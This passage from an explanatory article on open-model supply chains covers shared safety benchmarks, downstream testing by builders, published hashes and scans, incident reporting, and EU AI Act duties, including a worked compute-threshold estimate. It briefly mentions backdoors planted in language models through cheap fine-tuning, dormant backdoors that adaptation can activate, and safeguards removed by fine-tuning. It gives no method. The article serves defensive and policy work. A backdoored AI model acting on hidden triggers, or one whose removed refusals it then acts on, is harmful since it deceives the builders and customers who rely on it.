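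Shared tests are also becoming available. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of evaluations and training tools, on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis has built the risk categories from the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance into a public safety index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. It helps that an independent company runs the index, because NVIDIA publishes open models and sells the hardware that runs them, which gives it an interest in the results.

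The case for downstream testing is that nobody upstream knows how a builder will use the model. The developer of the furniture company's model couldn't have tested refund decisions, or a 4-bit copy that didn't exist yet. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* tells customers to test any model as part of their complete system, even after Microsoft's own checks. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, making the same point about security. Builders also have more reason than developers to look for faults that affect the builders' own customers, since a developer may prefer to publish flattering results.

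A hash, signature or scan result is valid for anyone with exactly the same file, so developers and hubs should produce these once and publish them. Refusals, gaps in error rates and tool permissions depend on the finished system, so only the builder can check them. A builder who relies on a published scan should still rescan the model after adapting it, because the adaptation may have activated a dormant backdoor.

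The division works only if builders report what they find. Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains give more people a chance to introduce a backdoor and make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm. They list incident reporting among the measures covered in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024). If the furniture company had sent the volunteer its test results along with the rejected copy's hash, other users of that file could have learned about the lost refusals.

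### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and a system built on one. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A builder who modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this usually happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

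A common estimate of training computation, in arithmetic operations, is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose the furniture company's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. If the company's 20,000 conversations average 500 tokens and training goes through them three times, fine-tuning takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit. If the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the guidelines set the limit for ordinary general-purpose models at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still far more than this fine-tuning uses. A builder who exceeds the limit has to document only the modification and the new training data.

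The amount of computation a modification takes is a poor measure of what it can do. An attacker could plant a backdoor like the one in the Semgrep demonstration while staying far below the limit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open models, argues more generally that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for models whose safeguards users can remove by fine-tuning.

The Act also requires model providers to give information to companies that build systems on their models. This includes the model's capabilities and limitations, its design, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Many builders who start from an open checkpoint therefore have no right to this documentation. They still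 get the public summary of the training content, but it is too general to reveal a few poisoned documents.

The exemption doesn't cover every model that people call open. The guidelines exclude licences that restrict use, for example by limiting the number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, so it probably doesn't qualify.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a builder who starts from an older checkpoint may still be waiting for its training summary.

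The furniture company also has duties as the provider of a system. Since August 2026, it has had to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. If it used the same model to screen job applicants, the Act would class the system as high-risk. The company would then have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and arrange human oversight, though those duties don't apply yet.
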